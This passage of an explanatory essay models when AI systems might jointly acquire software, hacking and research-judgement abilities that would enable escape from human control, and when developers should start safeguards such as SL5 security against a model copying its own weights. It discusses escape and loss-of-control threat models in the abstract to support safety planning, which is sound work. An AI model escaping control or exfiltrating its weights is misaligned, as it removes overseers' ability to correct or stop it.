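AI research also depends on judgement, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. People at Anthropic still make most of these decisions. METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI can't take over decisions about experiments, the supply of human judgement will limit research. AI's weak judgement would then delay both its ability to escape and the research that was supposed to improve that judgement.

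This makes a superhuman AI researcher a demanding milestone. A company wouldn't replace its best researchers with systems that choose experiments badly, so the AI Futures Project's forecast of this milestone for 2027 implies that AI will have research judgement by then. A forecaster who accepts the forecast should use that date for research judgement instead of the date suggested by the ability's own trend. Anyone who finds it implausible that judgement will arrive so soon has a reason to doubt the milestone too.

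There is some evidence that the gains are spreading. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Using the slope from METR's software tasks, that amounts to more than three and a half doublings in task length in half a year, faster than the headline trend. These are still coding tasks, and Anthropic chose and scored them. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment on a narrow part of research judgement, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

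Supporters of the argument also reply more generally that faster research can target whichever capabilities are missing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes this to sceptics but argues that if automated research produced a model that learned new work as people do, many lagging abilities might improve at once, including ones that nobody can score automatically. Christiano likewise argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still end up with abilities that people would have very little chance of controlling. Neither argument includes a date, and Patel's depends on a breakthrough that hasn't happened.

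A forecaster who does allow for the speed-up should avoid counting it twice. METR's software doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, so the latest figure already includes any acceleration so far. Halving it again would assume a second speed-up. The adjustment makes sense for trends measured before late 2025, such as the 2025 estimates for computer use.

METR's two ratings of models' judgement, based on how well they design new tests, cover roughly the year in which Anthropic's pace doubled. There is no comparable pair of ratings from earlier years, so we have no earlier trend to adjust and can't tell whether judgement sped up as well.

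## How to build and check a joint forecast

Even without a measured trend for judgement, a forecaster can estimate the chance that AI will have every required capability by a given date. This takes six steps:

1. List the routes to loss of control and the capabilities each route requires.
2. Give each capability a threshold, as a range of levels.
3. Turn the threshold, the present level and the rate of progress into a probability distribution of crossing dates.
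4. Choose a correlation between the dates, then repeat the calculation with other values.
5. Calculate the chance that every capability on a route has arrived by each date. If there are several routes, calculate the chance that at least one is open.
6. Report these chances, along with how likely each capability is to arrive last.

The second step is probably the weakest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives common thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but reports that important quantitative uncertainties remain. It still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological attack. Judgement and persuasion are harder to test than hacking, so their thresholds should have wider ranges.

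### The three-capability example with uncertain dates

In the earlier example, software crosses its threshold in month 8, hacking in month 10 and judgement in month 32. These months can serve as the medians of lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A lognormal suits waiting times because it excludes negative values and allows long delays.

Each date here has a log standard deviation of 0.5, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the median date by about 1.65. Judgement therefore has an 80% chance of crossing its threshold between months 17 and 61.

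The inputs justify this large a spread. If judgement's doubling time could easily be longer or shorter than 8 months by a factor of 1.5, that contributes about 0.4. If its threshold and present horizon are together uncertain by one of the four remaining doublings, that contributes about 0.25. The square root of the sum of the two contributions' squares is a little under 0.5. Software has only two doublings left, so the same one-doubling uncertainty would contribute about 0.5 alone. A more careful forecast would therefore give software a wider spread.

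The chance that a capability has crossed by month t is:

chance by month t = Φ(ln(t ÷ median) ÷ 0.5)

For month 24, the values in the outer brackets are 2.20 for software, 1.75 for hacking and −0.58 for judgement, which give chances of 98.6%, 96.0% and 28.2%. If the dates are independent, the chance that all three have arrived is the product, 27%. If they are fully correlated, judgement always arrives last, because it has the latest median and all three have the same spread, so the chance is judgement's own 28%.

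| By month | Software | Hacking | Judgement | All three, independent | All three, fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79% | 64% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 18 | 95% | 88% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| 24 | 99% | 96% | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 32 | over 99% | 99% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 48 | over 99% | over 99% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

If the arrival dates are independent, judgement arrives last 93% of the time, hacking 5% and software 2%. The correlation between the dates therefore hardly changes the joint forecast, except at the earliest dates, where full correlation doubles the small chance that all three capabilities have arrived.

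This changes if the median date for judgement is month 12. The chance that all three abilities have arrived by then is 25% if their dates are independent and 50% if they are fully correlated. With independent dates, judgement comes last only about half the time, so the forecaster would need good data on all three.

### When to start building safeguards

Safeguards take time to build, so the forecast has to say when to start:

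start date = month when the joint chance reaches the highest acceptable level − lead time

If the highest acceptable chance that AI has all three abilities is 10%, the example reaches that limit in month 17 with full correlation and month 18 with independence. Work on a safeguard that takes 12 months must therefore start by month 5. A developer who planned around the median, month 32, would start in month 20, and there would be an even chance that AI already had all three abilities when the safeguard was ready.

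A second route can leave the developer no slack. The earlier example also had a route that needed two abilities, expected in months 8 and 20. With the same spread around those dates, this route alone has a 10% chance of being open by about month 11, so the developer should start a 12-month safeguard immediately.

The 10% level is a choice about costs. If a month of having the safeguard too early and a month of lacking it each have a fixed cost, the total expected cost is lowest when:

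acceptable chance = cost of a month too early ÷ (cost of a month too early + cost of a month too late)

The right threshold for the joint chance is 10% if being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In the example, the joint chance reaches 1% between months 10 and 12, so again the work should start at once. We have no clear way to recover from a loss of control, which is a reason to set the threshold very low. But early safeguards also have drawbacks, such as slower research, and tests on weaker systems may not show whether a safeguard will hold against stronger ones.

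Some safeguards take much longer than a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Its first revision concentrates on measures that companies must plan years in advance, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, said the aim was to give US AI companies the option of this protection within three years, and ideally sooner.

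Much of the same protection would make it harder for a model to copy its own weights to an outside server. With a three-year lead time and a 10% limit, the developer in the example should have started 19 months before the forecast.

### How published forecasts combine several requirements

The best-known published forecasts concern AI that can automate coding or research, not AI that can escape control. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supplied the dates behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

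One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's trend to a required horizon. Lifland's median for that horizon was 10 years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. At their median doubling time of 4.5 months, the trend would take 28 months to go from Jurkovic's median to Lifland's and about five years to cross Lifland's range.

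Lifland gave more weight to the other method, which models the missing abilities directly instead of raising the required horizon to allow for them. It starts from the date AI reaches roughly the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and estimates the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table shows the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

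| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
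| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecast can add the gaps together because each milestone includes all the earlier ones plus something harder, so a gap is only the extra time needed after the previous milestone. In the three-capability example, the gaps would be 8 months for software, 2 more for hacking and 22 more for judgement. They add up to 32 months, the same as the latest date. Adding the full waits of 8, 10 and 32 months would give month 50, which is 18 months too late.

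A forecaster who adds up the gaps has to subtract the progress AI will already have made on each one while closing the earlier ones. Lifland did this for the third gap, guessing that AI would already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance by the time it reached the earlier milestones, though this share is very hard to estimate.

Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that the gap lengths were positively correlated. Positive correlation widens the range of a sum of gaps without changing its expected value, but it makes the expected latest of several parallel dates earlier. Because Lifland and Jurkovic's method fixes the order of the milestones in advance, it can't show which ability is likely to lag. A forecast of loss of control needs that information, since hacking and judgement have no natural order.

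The method is also sensitive to mistakes. Changes that Lifland made a month after publication moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025 the forecasters reported that a bug in the original code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development, which shifted the median by about nine months.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages: automating coding, automating research taste (the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments) and an intelligence explosion. The coding stage ends when AI becomes an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

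The group at first used METR's time horizon to decide how much progress the coding stage required. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. Among other changes, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. With his doubling time of 4 months, that cut moves the forecast about six months earlier, so roughly a third of the shift comes from his impression of one model.

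By August the group had lost some confidence in the required horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that "it's even unclear whether any finite value would". They added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers) as other ways to set the threshold.

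The simple version of the uplift method extrapolates the extra speed AI provides, which is uplift minus one. Kokotajlo put uplift in August at 2, the doubling time of the extra speed at 5 months and the automated coder's uplift at 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If the true uplift in August was only 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, a year later.

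Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three ways of setting the threshold and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because one person chose the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that existing views may have influenced its choices.

Uplift has one advantage over a time horizon in a joint forecast, which is that it measures the effect on real work and so already reflects any ability that agents lack. But its trend could still slow if a different ability became the limit. Halstead thinks this is plausible for what the update calls "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether AI systems reason soundly and do what people want. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill can't make up for them, they become the lagging capability for automated coding too. Partly for this reason, Halstead lowered the model's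 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

The three forecasters' dates for an automated coder in August were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are 26 months apart, but the 10% dates differ by only five months. The disagreement over the median hardly matters to anyone building safeguards to be ready by the 10% date. Work on a safeguard that takes a year to prepare would have had to start between January and June 2026, before the update came out. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, the group also brought forward its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

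### Checking a forecast before the joint date

Forecasters can't wait until the joint date to check their forecast, so they have to grade smaller predictions along the way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared progress on each measure with the scenario's predictions and concluded that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. A later note puts the July figure nearer 75%, and the August update gives 70% to 90%.

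*AI 2027* placed the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of that scenario's pace, the rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group's own model, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. The grades still depend on how the predictions are averaged and which trajectory is used for comparison. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from 65% to 75%. The time horizon was at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they originally displayed, which contained an error.

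The separate results also differed a lot. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Respondents to a separate survey expected a score of 88% on the coding test by the end of 2025, when the result was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Revenue isn't an ability, so this is weak evidence about the correlation between capabilities, but it shows that the same forecasters can be too optimistic about one measure and too cautious about another.

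Forecasters should grade each ability separately, because an average pace can hide a delay in one ability that pushes back the joint date. If software and hacking progressed at 120% of the predicted pace and judgement at 50%, the average would be 97%, which looks almost perfect. But judgement would not cross its threshold until month 64, so the joint forecast would be wrong by 32 months.

In the example, the judgement horizon is expected to grow from half an hour to 1 hour by month 8 and 2 hours by month 16. If it is already 2 hours in month 8, it has doubled every 4 months, and at that rate the remaining two doublings would take it to its threshold in month 16 instead of month 32. A 12-month safeguard started in month 5 would not be ready until month 17. One measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, so the forecaster should look for a second measurement before changing the median, but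 the developer has good reason to speed up work on the safeguard immediately.

Forecasters should also check whether their ranges are wide enough. About one result in five should fall outside an 80% range. If half do, the distributions are too narrow and the chances assigned to early dates are probably too low.

### The case against forecasting dates

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't make this kind of forecast. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for their book, they argue that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI is an easy call but predicting its date is a hard one. Similarly, when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could see that they were possible but could not have known that the first test was six years away.

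Past forecasts give them some support. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date of the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

The Olympiad example is a serious problem for the procedure above, which depends on estimates of small chances at early dates. A developer with a 10% limit would have treated that forecast as a reason to wait. Wider distributions help somewhat. In the three-capability example with full correlation, raising the log standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the 10% date from month 17 to about month 11, so work on a safeguard that takes 12 months has to start now. But forecasters have to guess how much wider to make the distributions.

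The main reply to this objection is that decisions about lead time require at least a rough date. Anyone who declines to start a three-year building project is assuming that the danger is unlikely within three years. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act soon under uncertainty, which doesn't require a median date. A forecast leads to the same advice whenever preparations would take longer than the time left before the chance of escape reaches the highest acceptable level. The two approaches differ when people use a late forecast as a reason to delay. The objection is strong in that case, because AI advances have often come earlier than expected.

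Another way to avoid predicting dates is to agree on triggers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes if-then rules that set who acts, and how, once a capability crosses a threshold. It warns that disagreement about where the threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends preparing for a range of futures with concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. If METR's latest trend continues, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks in about March 2027.

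A trigger for software ability gives no warning about judgement, so each ability on a route needs its own trigger. Triggers also can't replace forecasts when safeguards are slow to build. In the example, the threshold for judgement is a time horizon of 8 hours and the horizon doubles every 8 months, so three years' warning would require an alert at about 21 minutes. The horizon is already half an hour, which is past that level. Setting the alert level also requires an estimate of the doubling time, which is itself a forecast.

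### What the EU asks developers to forecast

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories that develop the most advanced models to making forecasts of this kind. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, these signatories define tiers, usually by what a model can do, with at least one tier that their models haven't reached. They then estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

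The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements to a model after its assessment, and signatories must act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. It doesn't require a date for each capability or an estimate of the correlation between them. A developer could define a loss-of-control tier as a set of several abilities, which would make its estimate a joint date, but it could also satisfy the wording by extending one trend to one threshold.

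METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) contains a template for these estimates, with blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the justification and the assumptions. METR says the purpose is to get safeguards in place in time. It also refers developers to the expert forecasts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which could supply dates for individual abilities.

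One of METR's example tiers for loss of control is a model that succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. METR published the tier in August 2025, when GPT-5's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was a little over two hours. A developer who applied the seven-month doubling time would have forecast an eight-hour horizon for about the end of August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached that level six months earlier. The software tasks aren't quite the same as realistic machine-learning projects, but a developer who scheduled safeguards around that median forecast would probably have been late.

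Outsiders may not be able to grade the developers' estimates. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks, but in METR's example they publish only summaries, "as necessary". In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting warned that at the AI Office it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a technical foresight unit, which could compare the developers' forecasts with what their models later do.
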